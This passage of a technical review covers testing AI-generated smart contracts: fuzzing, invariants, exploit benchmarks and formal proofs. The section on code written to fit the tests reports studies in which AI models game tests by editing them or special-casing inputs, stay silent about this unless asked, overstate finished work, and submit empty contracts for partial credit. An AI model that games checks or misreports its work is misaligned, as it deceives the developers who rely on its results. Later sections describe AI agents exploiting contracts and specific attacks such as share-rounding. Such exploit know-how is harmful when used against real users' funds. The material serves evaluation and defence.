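
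Studies that relied on manual review or further attacks also found many faulty patches. In *SoK* (2026), a study of an AI security competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, reviewers found that 20 of 53 patches by one general agent and 26 of 57 by another had passed every automatic check but were wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* puts the share of such patches at about 20 per cent for the best combination of model and software. In *P2Patch* (2026), 41 per cent of runs produced a patch that blocked the original attack but failed against another attack on the same fault.

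*SoK* also found that the more accurate systems in the competition tended to try several attacks, fuzz the program after patching it, or have a language model review the patch. A developer repairing a smart contract could likewise test a fix against versions of the known attack with different amounts, callers and call orders before accepting it.

### Code written to fit the tests

Tests with accidental gaps become even less reliable when a model optimises for passing them. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If tests determine the score, a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in every frontier model it tested, and found that reinforcement learning for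 reasoning substantially increased the rate.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating on tests by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass. One altered test expects 3 where the right answer is 2. They told the model to follow the written description if the tests contradicted it, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9 per cent of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing special cases for the test inputs, counting how often the test had called a function, or returning an object that compared as equal to anything.

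Those models date from 2025, but newer models still show this behaviour. *Truthgate* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Whenever the models cheated without being prompted to, they wrote special cases into the solution. They almost never mentioned this unless asked, but admitted it when they were. Developers should therefore ask directly whether any code exists only to satisfy a test, although models may not answer honestly in other settings.

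Cheating rates on impossible tasks don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution exists. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of more ordinary tasks. The agents removed 101 assertions from existing test files, but the study found no case where these edits hid a failure of the original tests. It also confirmed 13 cases in which an agent overstated how much it had finished.

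Agents probably stop once the visible tests pass more often than they deliberately cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 large programs, such as a database and an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
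|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier, genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |

The database could join two tables and could group rows, but it failed when a query did both, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. This resembles the inconsistencies between functions in whole generated contracts. The stored-answer compiler was a cheat, a 2,900-line table of results for the visible test programs. The search procedure chose the version with the best score on the visible tests, so it selected this table over the genuine compiler.

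Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", but the name is misleading. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since the program may just contain an ordinary mistake. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits. The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

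### Hidden and independently written tests

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies for cheating:

- **Clearer instructions.** On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. A similar change helped much less on SWE-bench, where the rate fell from 66 to 54 per cent.
- **A way to give up.** On the same SWE-bench tasks, allowing GPT-5 to ask for human help lowered the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
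- **Read-only tests.** These prevent a model from editing the tests but not from writing special cases.
- **Hidden tests.** These reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

The last result follows partly from the design, because a model can't match a wrong answer it never sees. Developers can avoid much of the loss in performance by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another for the final decision. *Truthgate* runs its hidden checks on a copy of the agent's work after the agent's environment has shut down, so the agent cannot alter the checks or their results.

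Adding visible tests is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap for the database shrank from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Hidden tests lose their value if the agent keeps seeing their results, as it did in *SolAgent*'s repair loop. A team that uses a hidden failure to guide a repair should write a new test for the final check.

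The person or model writing the hidden tests should also work from the specification without seeing the generated code. A different model may help, but both models could misread an ambiguous specification in the same way, so someone who understands the contract's purpose should calculate the expected results for cases where money could be lost.

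## How does fuzzing reach faults that need a sequence of calls?

Hidden tests cover only the cases someone thought to write. A fuzzer generates its own cases, and a stateful fuzzer generates sequences of calls, so it can, for example, open a sale, buy tokens and withdraw the proceeds even if nobody planned that order. *SolBehave* used the fuzzer Echidna on one function at a time, but Echidna normally mixes calls to all of a contract's functions. *Echidna* (Grieco, Song and colleagues) introduced the fuzzer as an open-source tool that looks for violations of assertions and tester-defined properties.

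### Echidna step by step

*How to use Echidna to test smart contracts*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, includes a token contract with three functions. `airdrop` sets the caller's balance to 1,000, `consume` subtracts 1 and `backdoor` adds 1. The tester writes a Solidity function that returns true or false to check the invariant that the balance never exceeds 1,000.

Trail of Bits' *Frequently Asked Questions about Echidna* and Trail of Bits' *Configuration options* describe what happens next:

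1. Echidna deploys the contract and checks the invariant before making any calls.
2. It generates a sequence of 100 calls, choosing the functions, the arguments, the payments, the delays between calls (up to a week) and one of three senders for each call.
3. It runs the calls one at a time and checks the invariant as it goes.
4. If a call adds coverage, Echidna saves the sequence up to that call in a collection called the corpus.
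5. It resets the contract to its state just after deployment and builds the next sequence, often by changing a saved one. It reuses a sequence more often if it took longer to find.
6. If the invariant fails, Echidna shrinks the sequence. It makes up to 5,000 attempts to find a simpler version that still fails.

Suppose a failing sequence contains the calls `consume`, `airdrop`, `consume`, `backdoor` and `backdoor`. The first call reverts because the balance is zero, and the next four change the balance to 1,000, 999, 1,000 and 1,001 in turn. Shrinking removes the calls that are not needed to reproduce the failure and leaves `airdrop`, `backdoor`, which a developer can understand at a glance.

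Echidna's coverage records which lines ran, how each call ended, and how deeply contracts had called one another at that point. A call that reverts at a guard therefore counts separately from one that gets past it.

### Why the order is hard to find

Delvecchio and colleagues report that the median contract in *SolBehave* has 16 functions that can change its state. There are 16^5 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of five calls to these functions, not counting the choice of arguments. By default, Echidna stops after 50,000 calls, or 500 sequences of 100. These contain 48,000 runs of five consecutive calls, which can cover less than 5 per cent of the possible five-call sequences.

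The calls that expose a fault do not have to be consecutive, though. If a fuzzer picks each function at random, a sequence of 100 calls contains any given five in the right order about 76 per cent of the time. The main obstacles are that the calls also need the right arguments and that other calls in between can undo their effects.

The Ethereum tutorial has an example of both. Its contract breaks an invariant after the calls `f(12)`, `g(8)`, `h(42)` and `i()`, and each call after the first works only if the previous one succeeded. Two other functions reset everything. With those functions included, Echidna reported the invariant as "passing". When the tester excluded them, Echidna found the four calls almost immediately.

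Resets make the full sequence unlikely to occur by chance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a fuzzer picks the six functions equally often, guesses a required argument correctly one time in ten, and gets no help from coverage. After `f(12)`, the chance that `g(8)` comes before a reset is 1 in 21. The chance for `h(42)` is the same, and for `i()` it is 1 in 3, so about one in 1,300 attempts that reach `f(12)` completes the sequence.

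If a tester excludes functions, the fuzzer can't find a fault that needs one of them. The tester can run the fuzzer both with and without those functions.

### IR-Fuzz and MuFuzz

A fuzzer can also work out a promising call order from the code. *Rethinking Smart Contract Fuzzing* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) presents IR-Fuzz, which calls functions that write a variable before functions that read it. For each write in a function, IR-Fuzz gives that function one point for every read of the same variable in another function. In the paper's example, a guessing game, `guess` scores 6 and `getReward` scores 2, so IR-Fuzz calls `guess` first.

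One pass through this order may not be enough. In a crowdsale with a goal of 100 ether, `invest` adds to the total while the total is below the goal. Once the total reaches the goal, the next call to `invest` marks the sale as successful, and only then can the owner use `withdraw`. The fuzzer therefore has to call `invest` twice. IR-Fuzz handles such cases by running the whole order twice with different arguments.

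*MuFuzz* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule for the initial order but repeats only functions that both read and change a variable that determines which branch the code takes. For the crowdsale, this gives `invest`, `refund`, `invest`, `withdraw`.

Both tools then choose arguments by branch distance, which measures how close an input came to satisfying a condition. If a game requires a payment of exactly 88 finney (thousandths of an ether), a payment of 100 misses by 12 and a payment of 1,000 misses by 912. The fuzzer keeps the closer payment and changes it further, instead of guessing at random among 2^256 values. MuFuzz also tests which parts of an input it can change without losing progress, and changes only those. Both tools spend more time on deeply nested branches and on code with risky instructions.

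Liu and colleagues compared branch coverage on 12,515 real contracts. The table derives the figures for the older fuzzers from the published differences.

| Fuzzer | Small contracts | Large contracts |
|---|---|---|
| sFuzz | 61.9% | 59.9% |
| ILF | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| ConFuzzius | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| IR-Fuzz | 90.1% | 79.1% |

On a different set of 21,147 contracts, MuFuzz covered 90 per cent of branches in small contracts and 82 per cent in large ones. After ten seconds on the large contracts, it had covered 70 per cent of branches, compared with 65 per cent for IR-Fuzz and 32 per cent for sFuzz, which orders calls at random.

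The order explains only part of these gains. When Liu and colleagues replaced IR-Fuzz's ordering with a random one, average coverage fell from 85.7 to 62.0 per cent. When they made the fuzzer spend equal time on every branch, coverage fell further, to 42.6 per cent. In a similar experiment with MuFuzz, removing the ordering had the largest effect, reducing coverage by 18 per cent on small contracts and 26 per cent on large ones.

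MuFuzz also detected more known faults than IR-Fuzz (195 against 136), but 25 of the extra 59 belong to two types that IR-Fuzz doesn't look for. MuFuzz raised 86 alarms on 100 heavily used contracts, and a manual check confirmed 81. All these comparisons come from the tools' own developers. Chadt (2024) observes in *Olympia* that smart contract fuzzers have been hard to compare objectively, and offers a generator of benchmark contracts for this purpose.

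High coverage also doesn't help if the fuzzer has no check for the fault. In the simplified crowdsale in the MuFuzz paper, `invest` takes the amount as an argument and never compares it with the payment. Suppose an honest user invests 60 ether. An attacker then calls `invest` with an amount of 30 ether, pays nothing, and calls `refund` to collect 30 ether of the honest user's money. None of the nine types of fault that MuFuzz checks for covers this, so it could run every line of code involved in the theft without reporting it. A fuzzer could catch the fault by checking that, while the sale is open, the contract holds at least as much ether as it has recorded in investments. The attacker's first call breaks this invariant because the contract then holds 60 ether but has recorded 90.

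### Invariants about money

That rule is an example of solvency, meaning a contract's assets cover what it owes. Another common invariant is conservation, meaning tokens don't appear or vanish without a reason. Recon's *How To Define Invariants* gives a version for vaults, in which the total supply of shares must be at least the sum of the shares credited to each user.

A third kind forbids free profit. Park's *Generalized property tests for ERC4626 vaults* expresses this as a round trip. If a user pays for N new shares and immediately withdraws the same payment, the withdrawal must use up at least N shares. A vault that rounds down the number of shares needed for a withdrawal can fail this test, and a user could then slowly drain it by repeating the round trip.

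Park ran a set of such properties on about 100 deployed vaults and found that several failed the round-trip test because of rounding. The gain per trip was tiny, for example a couple of hundred-millionths of a bitcoin, but it could exceed the transaction fees on a cheap blockchain. The properties use only a vault's public functions, so they work on vaults with very different code. Trail of Bits' *Reusable properties for Ethereum contracts* (2023) announced a similar library of 168 properties, including 37 for vaults.

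However, the usual invariants miss the share-rounding attack described earlier. In this attack, the first depositor pays in 1 unit, donates 10,000, and waits for someone else to deposit 15,000. The vault then holds 25,001 units against two shares, one per user, and either user can redeem their share for 12,500 units.

| Invariant | Check after the second deposit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vault can pay for all shares | 25,001 units cover 2 × 12,500 | Holds |
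| Users' shares add up to the total | 1 + 1 = 2 | Holds |
| A round trip makes no profit | 15,000 in, 12,500 out | Holds |
| A round trip loses less than one share's value | Loss of 2,500, share worth 12,500 | Holds |
| A round trip loses at most 1 per cent | Loss of 2,500, limit of 150 | Fails |
| Nobody takes out more than they put in, including donations | 10,001 in, 12,500 out | Fails |

The round-trip test in the third row looks for a gain, but the victim makes a loss. The fourth row limits the loss, and its limit seems reasonable because ordinary rounding can cost a depositor almost one share. But the attack works by making a single share very expensive, which raises the limit along with the loss. The limit has to be a share of the deposit instead:

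```solidity
function roundTrip(uint256 amount) public {
    require(amount >= 1000);
    uint256 shares = vault.deposit(amount, address(this));
    uint256 back = vault.redeem(shares, address(this), address(this));
    assert(back <= amount);
    assert(back >= amount - amount / 100);
}
```

The `require` line excludes very small deposits, which can lose a large percentage even in a sound vault. The right minimum and percentage depend on the vault, so somebody has to decide how much rounding a depositor should accept. The last two lines must use `assert`, because Echidna's assertion tests do not report a failed `require`.

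Donations in the last row of the table need similar care. If the test counts only deposits as money paid in, a first depositor who deposits 1 unit, donates 10,000 and takes everything out again appears to make a profit of 10,000 units, although they have only recovered their own money. A tester who removed donations from the test to avoid this false alarm would also prevent the fuzzer from ever carrying out the attack. Counting donations as money paid in solves the problem. The test needs a further adjustment for a vault that earns interest, because its users should be able to take out more than they put in.

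Even with the right invariant, the fuzzer has to reach the dangerous state, which involves several difficulties:

- The donation is a call to the token contract, not to the vault. Echidna calls other deployed contracts only if the tester switches on an option for this or adds a function that makes the donation.
- Ordering calls by the vault's own variables doesn't help. As the security firm Cyfrin explains, many early vaults read their holdings from the token contract, so the donation changes the share price without writing to any variable in the vault.
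- A nearly empty vault runs the same lines as a full one. A tiny first deposit therefore adds no coverage that an ordinary one would not, and nothing steers the fuzzer towards it.
- If the fuzzer draws amounts evenly from 1 to 1,000,000, a first deposit of 10 units or fewer comes up only once in 100,000 attempts.

A tester can deal with the last two by making some test functions use very small amounts. Echidna also has an optimisation mode, which searches for the sequence that makes a chosen number as large as possible. If that number is the depositor's percentage loss, the tester doesn't have to set a limit in advance, and the fuzzer can build on each sequence that increases the loss.

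### Tests from a state machine

Invariants describe what must stay true, while a state machine describes which calls a contract should accept at each stage. One example is an escrow contract with four states and five functions. The buyer pays, the seller ships the goods, and the buyer releases the money. The buyer can cancel before paying, and the seller can refund the money before shipping.

| State | `pay` | `cancel` | `ship` | `refund` | `release` |
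|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | → Paid | → Closed | Reverts | Reverts | Reverts |
| Paid | Reverts | Reverts | → Shipped | → Closed | Reverts |
| Shipped | Reverts | Reverts | Reverts | Reverts | → Closed |
| Closed | Reverts | Reverts | Reverts | Reverts | Reverts |

The table has 20 combinations, of which 5 are legal, so a full set of tests also checks that the other 15 revert. Each test first brings the contract into the required state through legal calls. For example, the test for `refund` after shipping calls `pay`, `ship` and then `refund`, and fails if the refund succeeds. If a model omitted the guard, the seller's refund would go through even though the goods had shipped. *SolBehave*'s graph-guided test discards calls that the original contract rejects, so it would not include this case.

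Twenty tests are a minimum, because a contract can reach the same state by different routes. The escrow closes after a cancellation, a refund or a release. A faulty version might record the closure after a refund but not after a release, and then allow a second release. Testing all five functions after each of the three routes takes 15 tests instead of 5, for a total of 30. Trying every call as the buyer, the seller and an outsider would triple this to 90, which is still a small number for a computer.

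In *SmartEval*, Goel and colleagues propose as future work to generate such tests automatically from the state machines in their dataset. The tests would check that legal moves succeed and illegal moves revert. Each restriction on the caller would also be tested with an unauthorised caller. If a test failed, the contract would go back to the model for repair. Someone would need to check the state machines first, because a language model extracted them from existing code and the tests could otherwise enforce the original developer's mistakes.

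A fuzzer can run the same checks over much longer sequences of calls. The tester writes a small contract that keeps its own record of the expected state and compares it with the escrow's response after every call. The table doesn't cover amounts, so a refund that moves the escrow to "Closed" but pays the buyer half the money passes all 20 tests. The tester still needs an invariant that the money paid out equals the money paid in.

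### Invariants written by language models

Writing good invariants takes time and knowledge of the contract, so researchers also use language models to propose them. Delvecchio and colleagues mention LLM4FUZZ, which guides a fuzzer with correctness conditions that a model inferred. Goel and colleagues cite SmartInv and SmartSys, which use large models to look for faults that static analysers miss.

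A plausible invariant can still be wrong or useless. For example, a model that reads a vault's code might suggest that the value of a share must never fall. A rule like this would have exposed the rounding fault at Balancer, but it also fails whenever a vault's investments lose money. The model might instead suggest that all users' shares must add up to the total, which is true, but the share-rounding attack doesn't violate it. The model may also copy a fault from the code into the invariant, as it can when it writes ordinary tests.

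Counting the faults that the invariants detect is not enough to evaluate them, because an invariant that always returns false would "detect" every fault. A fair evaluation would run the same invariants on faulty contracts and their corrected versions, and report both the faults found and the false alarms.

Fuzzing makes the false alarms easier to deal with, because each one comes with the short sequence of calls that triggered it. A developer who sees that a share lost value after an investment failed can quickly reject the invariant, but if the loss followed a series of tiny swaps, the developer has probably found a fault.

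### When the fuzzer finds nothing

A fuzzer may miss a fault that is reachable only when the inputs meet a narrow condition. A function in the Ethereum tutorial requires its first argument to be 42, its second to be 129, and its third to be 333 more than its fourth. Echidna met the first two conditions with the help of constants that Slither can extract from the code. It did not meet the third, which compares two arguments with each other, so it reported the invariant as passing. The coverage report showed that no call had got past the third condition. When the tester added a call with suitable values to the corpus, the invariant failed at once.

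Symbolic execution handles this kind of condition well, because a solver can find two numbers that differ by 333. Trail of Bits' *Hybrid fuzzing* (2022) describes a tool that alternates between fuzzing and symbolic execution. Echidna first collects a corpus, then symbolic execution follows each input through the contract and produces new inputs for the next round. Echidna now includes symbolic execution as an option that is off by default. Branch distance could also help, because it measures how close the two numbers are to the required difference. It is little use when a condition depends on a cryptographic hash, because a near miss doesn't help find the right input.

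Faults that involve other contracts can also go undetected. Testers often replace a price oracle with a stand-in that always returns the same price, so a lending contract may pass every test even though an attacker could manipulate the real price. Echidna can make the test more realistic by loading deployed contracts from a live blockchain, but only if the tester includes the contracts that matter. Euler's *Attack Vectors, Manipulation Mechanisms, and Mitigations* points out that vault shares can serve as collateral for loans, so a manipulated share price can hurt a lender whose contract the vault's developers have never seen. The vault's own tests may not reveal that harm.

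Even without such obstacles, a fuzzer can miss rare sequences. If one random sequence in 10,000 breaks an invariant, a run of 500 sequences will miss it 95 per cent of the time. Coverage feedback can improve these odds, but an attacker who has read the code doesn't depend on chance. Trail of Bits says that how long to run a fuzzer is an open research question and suggests using coverage to decide whether to continue. Repeating a run with the same random seed adds little. Peng and colleagues fixed the seed in SolEval to make the results reproducible, but a developer looking for new faults should change it.

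An invariant can hold only because the test is broken. If the test accounts hold no tokens, every deposit reverts, so every invariant about deposits holds. Trail of Bits suggests adding a property that always returns false, to confirm that Echidna is running the tests. A more demanding check is to delete a guard from a copy of the contract, such as the balance check in `withdraw`, and see whether the fuzzer reports the resulting fault.

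## Can an attempted attack measure economic correctness?

A fuzzer checks invariants, each written by someone who foresaw a particular kind of loss. A flaw in a contract's economic logic may let an attacker take other people's money without violating any of them. An attack-based test needs only the rule that nobody should take out more than they put in, which suits almost any contract. An AI agent then searches for a way to break that rule.

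### Profit as a test oracle

Blockchains suit this kind of test because the same starting state and the same transactions always give the same result. A typical evaluation has four steps:

1. The tester copies the blockchain's state at a chosen block into a sandbox, an environment with no connection to the live chain. The copy includes the contract's funds, the exchanges where its tokens trade, and the other contracts it calls.
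2. The agent receives the contract's address or source code and, in some set-ups, a starting balance.
3. The agent reads the code, tries transactions on the copy, and revises them according to the results.
4. The tester runs the agent's final transactions on a fresh copy and compares the agent's balance before and after.

Measuring the gain is the difficult part. *EF/CF* (2023), an earlier fuzzer, reports a fault if the total ether in the accounts the attacker controls has risen. This often fails for token contracts, where the stolen value isn't in ether. *V2E* (2026) likewise found that contracts hold so many kinds of asset that fixed rules for recognising profit will miss some transfers of value. A tester can require the agent to sell its gains for the blockchain's own currency, or can value each token in dollars at the prices on the copied exchanges.

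Partial credit for anything other than profit can also mislead. Huang and colleagues at first gave 0.3 points out of 1 for an attack script that merely compiled, and agents collected the points by submitting empty contracts. The final version of the scoring gives credit only for money taken.

### Anthropic's study of past attacks

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a joint project between Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. It contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency and has 60 minutes to find a fault and write a script that exploits it. The attempt counts as a success if the script increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units. This threshold is meant to exclude tiny trading profits that involve no fault.

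Ten models, given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated proceeds. Some of these attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers separately examined contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these (55.9 per cent), for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts from after its own cutoff, for $3.7 million.

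Proceeds from exploiting the 2025 contracts rose 920-fold over the year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million, doubling about every 1.3 months, while the share of contracts exploited rose 28-fold, from 2 to 55.9 per cent. Two contracts account for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million, so the trend depends heavily on when a model first exploited them and how thoroughly. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of the two, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same contract because it went on to drain every exchange pool that the fault affected.

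The proceeds of an attempted attack are a reasonable measure of what an attacker could steal, but a poor measure of how badly the contract is written. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a loss depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of the code.

The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known faults. Both agents found two new faults, worth $3,694 in total to an attacker. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have broken even, but a developer could easily afford the $1.22 it cost to check each contract. In one of the two faulty contracts, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also credited the user with tokens. If the developers had labeled the function `view`, the compiler would have rejected it for changing the contract's state.

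Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts whose exploits became known after 1 January. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next model. They put the doubling time since Opus 4.5 at 0.7 months. Since no model can exceed a 100 per cent success rate, these contracts can now separate stronger models only by how much they take from each one.

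### EVMbench

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, the benchmark of audit-contest faults mentioned earlier, in February 2026. Many of these faults never led to a theft. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the number of faults and the best score for each task at launch.

| Task | Faults | How the benchmark grades it | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
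| Detect | 120 | A language model checks the agent's report for the known faults | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | 45 | The project's tests must pass and the attack must fail | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | 24 | A program replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives 117 faults and an exploit score of 71.0 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. It suggests that agents do best at exploitation because the goal is explicit, so they can keep trying until the money is gone. When asked to detect faults, they sometimes stop after the first one.

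An agent that takes part of the money gets part of the credit, so the 72.2 per cent is not the share of attacks that fully succeeded. The score also varies a great deal between runs. When *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* repeated the test through a third-party provider, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4 and 49.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed.

Some of the benchmark's answers are also wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of the dataset and judged at least four faults labelled "high severity" to be impossible to exploit. One supposed attack relied on a subtraction wrapping below zero, but the contract used a version of Solidity that reverts in that case. An agent that reports such a fault earns credit on detection but not on exploitation, because the attack would fail when the grader ran it.

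### Four tests with very different results

EVMbench runs its exploit tasks on a newly created blockchain, with stand-ins for some outside contracts. Copies of the live chain are more realistic, but results from tests that use them differ sharply. The table shows results for recent attacks, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The first and third rows come from the Anthropic tests, the second from *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, and the last from Huang and colleagues.

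| Model | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Source code and ample funds; eight attempts of up to 60 minutes | 13 of 20 exploited |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and four others | No hints; agents had to obtain the tokens they needed; up to six hours | 0 of 22 exploited by any model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Eight attempts | 12 of 12 exploited |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Type and location of the fault given; up to 30 minutes | 38.8% of the real attackers' profit, on average |

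Weaker models can't explain the zero in the second test, because Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5. The attacks may have been harder, and the agents had less help. They spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on a plan, even though the best of them had identified 65 per cent of the faults when asked only to detect them. Running the same agents on the same 22 contracts with ample funds and several attempts would show how much the test conditions affected the result.

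The most recent of these results date from spring 2026, so they probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Why a patch has to pass two tests

The simplest way to stop an attack on a function is to make the function revert every time, but then nobody can use it. Huang and colleagues therefore replay the original attack, which must revert or earn less than 1 per cent of its original profit. They then replay past transactions by ordinary users, which must all still succeed.

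| Model | Attack blocked | Attack blocked and normal use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |

With only the first test, Gemini would look almost perfect. With both, it comes last in the table.

A patch can pass both tests while stopping only the known attack, for example by refusing calls from the original attacker's address. The second test also covers only the uses of the function that appear in the replayed transactions.

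Agents have done much better at repairing general software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 faults that had earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90 per cent of the faults it was given but exploited only 32.5 per cent. Part of the low patching score in EVMbench comes from having to find the fault first, since GPT-5.2 reached 90.2 per cent when the prompt identified the broken mechanism. That doesn't explain the low scores in the table above, where the agents were given the type and location of the fault. Replaying real transactions may test normal use more strictly than the other benchmarks do.

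### Known faults in the training data

About 36 of EVMbench's 40 projects date from before August 2025, so newer models may have read the audit reports during training.

Huang and colleagues compared attacks from before 2025 with later ones and found that Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3 to 20.9 per cent, while its exploit score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent. They suggest that a published description is enough for a model to name a fault, but that an attack still requires working code. Later contracts may also be harder for other reasons. The comparison could also understate the effect of memory, because it treats every attack since January 2025 as unseen, while OpenZeppelin puts GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff at August 2025.

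Memorization alone can't explain the Anthropic results, because the models exploited about the same share of contracts from after their training cutoffs as they did of the whole set. Memorization is mostly not a concern for a newly generated contract, unless the model that generated it copied a familiar design along with its faults.

### Faults that make nobody richer

A contract can lose its users' money without enriching an attacker. For example, if a withdrawal function always reverts, the deposits stay in the contract permanently. An agent that searches for profitable attacks may not report this flaw.

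A profit test can also miss the harm done by the share-rounding attack. If the vault has one virtual share, the attacker loses money but still harms the second depositor, so the test records a failed attack. The undefended vault could pass too, because the theft requires someone else to make a deposit, and only the agent acts in a copy of the chain. The tester has to add simulated users who deposit and withdraw, and should measure their losses as well as the agent's gains.

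*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) offers a more general method. The tester writes the forbidden outcome as a Solidity test with gaps for the attacker's contracts, transactions and amounts. GPT-5 fills the gaps, and the tool runs the test. If the outcome occurs, anyone can repeat the run to confirm it. If not, GPT-5 receives the reason and tries again. A tester could use this to look for a state in which a depositor can no longer withdraw.

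The method again requires a well-chosen property. In one of the paper's examples, a withdrawal from a bank contract should leave every other user's balance unchanged. This property fails because the recipient of a withdrawal can have another account make a deposit before the call ends. Nobody loses anything, so this violation, unlike a stolen balance, is no reason to change the contract.

### How the market affects the result

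The fault in the rewards function was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025. Exploiting the same code in June, when more money was available to trade against the token, could have yielded nearly $19,000.

An attacker who creates tokens from nothing still has to sell them. On an exchange that keeps the product of its two balances constant, selling x tokens to a pool with T tokens and R ether yields R × x ÷ (T + x) ether, ignoring fees. The proceeds stay below R however many tokens the attacker sells. For example, if the pool holds 1 million tokens and the attacker sells 9 million, the attacker receives 90% of the pool's ether.

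| Ether in the pool | Attacker's proceeds in ether | Result with a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | No exploit |
| 10 | 9 | Exploit |
| 1,000 | 900 | Exploit |

A contract can pass an attempted-attack test while its token is obscure, then become worth attacking once the token is popular. A new contract has no market, so its developers have to choose the deposits and pool sizes for the test. They should include amounts as large as they hope the contract will one day hold.

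The threshold can also exclude a small rounding gain that an attacker could repeat thousands of times. A gain above the threshold isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent can profit honestly from a price difference between two exchanges. Before treating a gain as a fault, the tester should trace whose money it was.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack that takes users' money is strong evidence of a fault, because anyone can replay it. A failed attack shows only that one agent, with a given budget and chain state, found no way to profit.

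A failed attack is more reassuring when the agent often succeeds against contracts with known faults. Suppose again that 20 of 100 contracts each have an exploitable fault. An agent that exploits 65 per cent of them, as Opus 4.5 did in the Anthropic test, breaks 13 and leaves 7 faulty contracts among the other 87. A failed attack then lowers the probability of a fault from 20 to about 8 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for the static analyser in the earlier example. With an agent like those that exploited none of 22, the probability stays at 20 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is probably too low, because the Anthropic benchmark contains only faults that real attackers had exploited, usually within a single transaction.

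In all these benchmarks, agents attack existing contracts. Letting the same agents attack generated contracts and the human-written originals, with equal deposits and budgets, would directly compare how safely the two kinds of contract handle money.

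## What does a formal proof establish, and what does it leave out?

A formal proof can show that a smart contract has a particular property for every input and every sequence of calls, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out that a more persistent attacker would succeed. But the proof applies only to the property that someone wrote down, and it depends on assumptions about the compiler, the blockchain and any other contracts involved.

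### Preconditions and postconditions

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs and states for which the function has to work, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true when it finishes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a search for the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. The precondition is that the list is sorted. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires a 20 at the returned position would also accept position 3, so a prover could certify a program that gives the wrong answer.

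Preconditions need particular care on a blockchain, because callers don't have to satisfy them. Suppose the specification of a vault's `withdraw` function assumes that the caller's balance covers the amount. A version that doesn't check the balance then meets the specification, because the proof doesn't cover a request for 150 from a balance of 100. For a public function, the specification should instead require such a call to revert.

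### Proving that a vault's balances add up

An invariant has to hold after any number of calls, so checking the possible sequences one by one cannot prove it. The usual method is induction, which means showing that the invariant holds at deployment and that every function preserves it if it held before the call. An invariant that passes both steps is called inductive.

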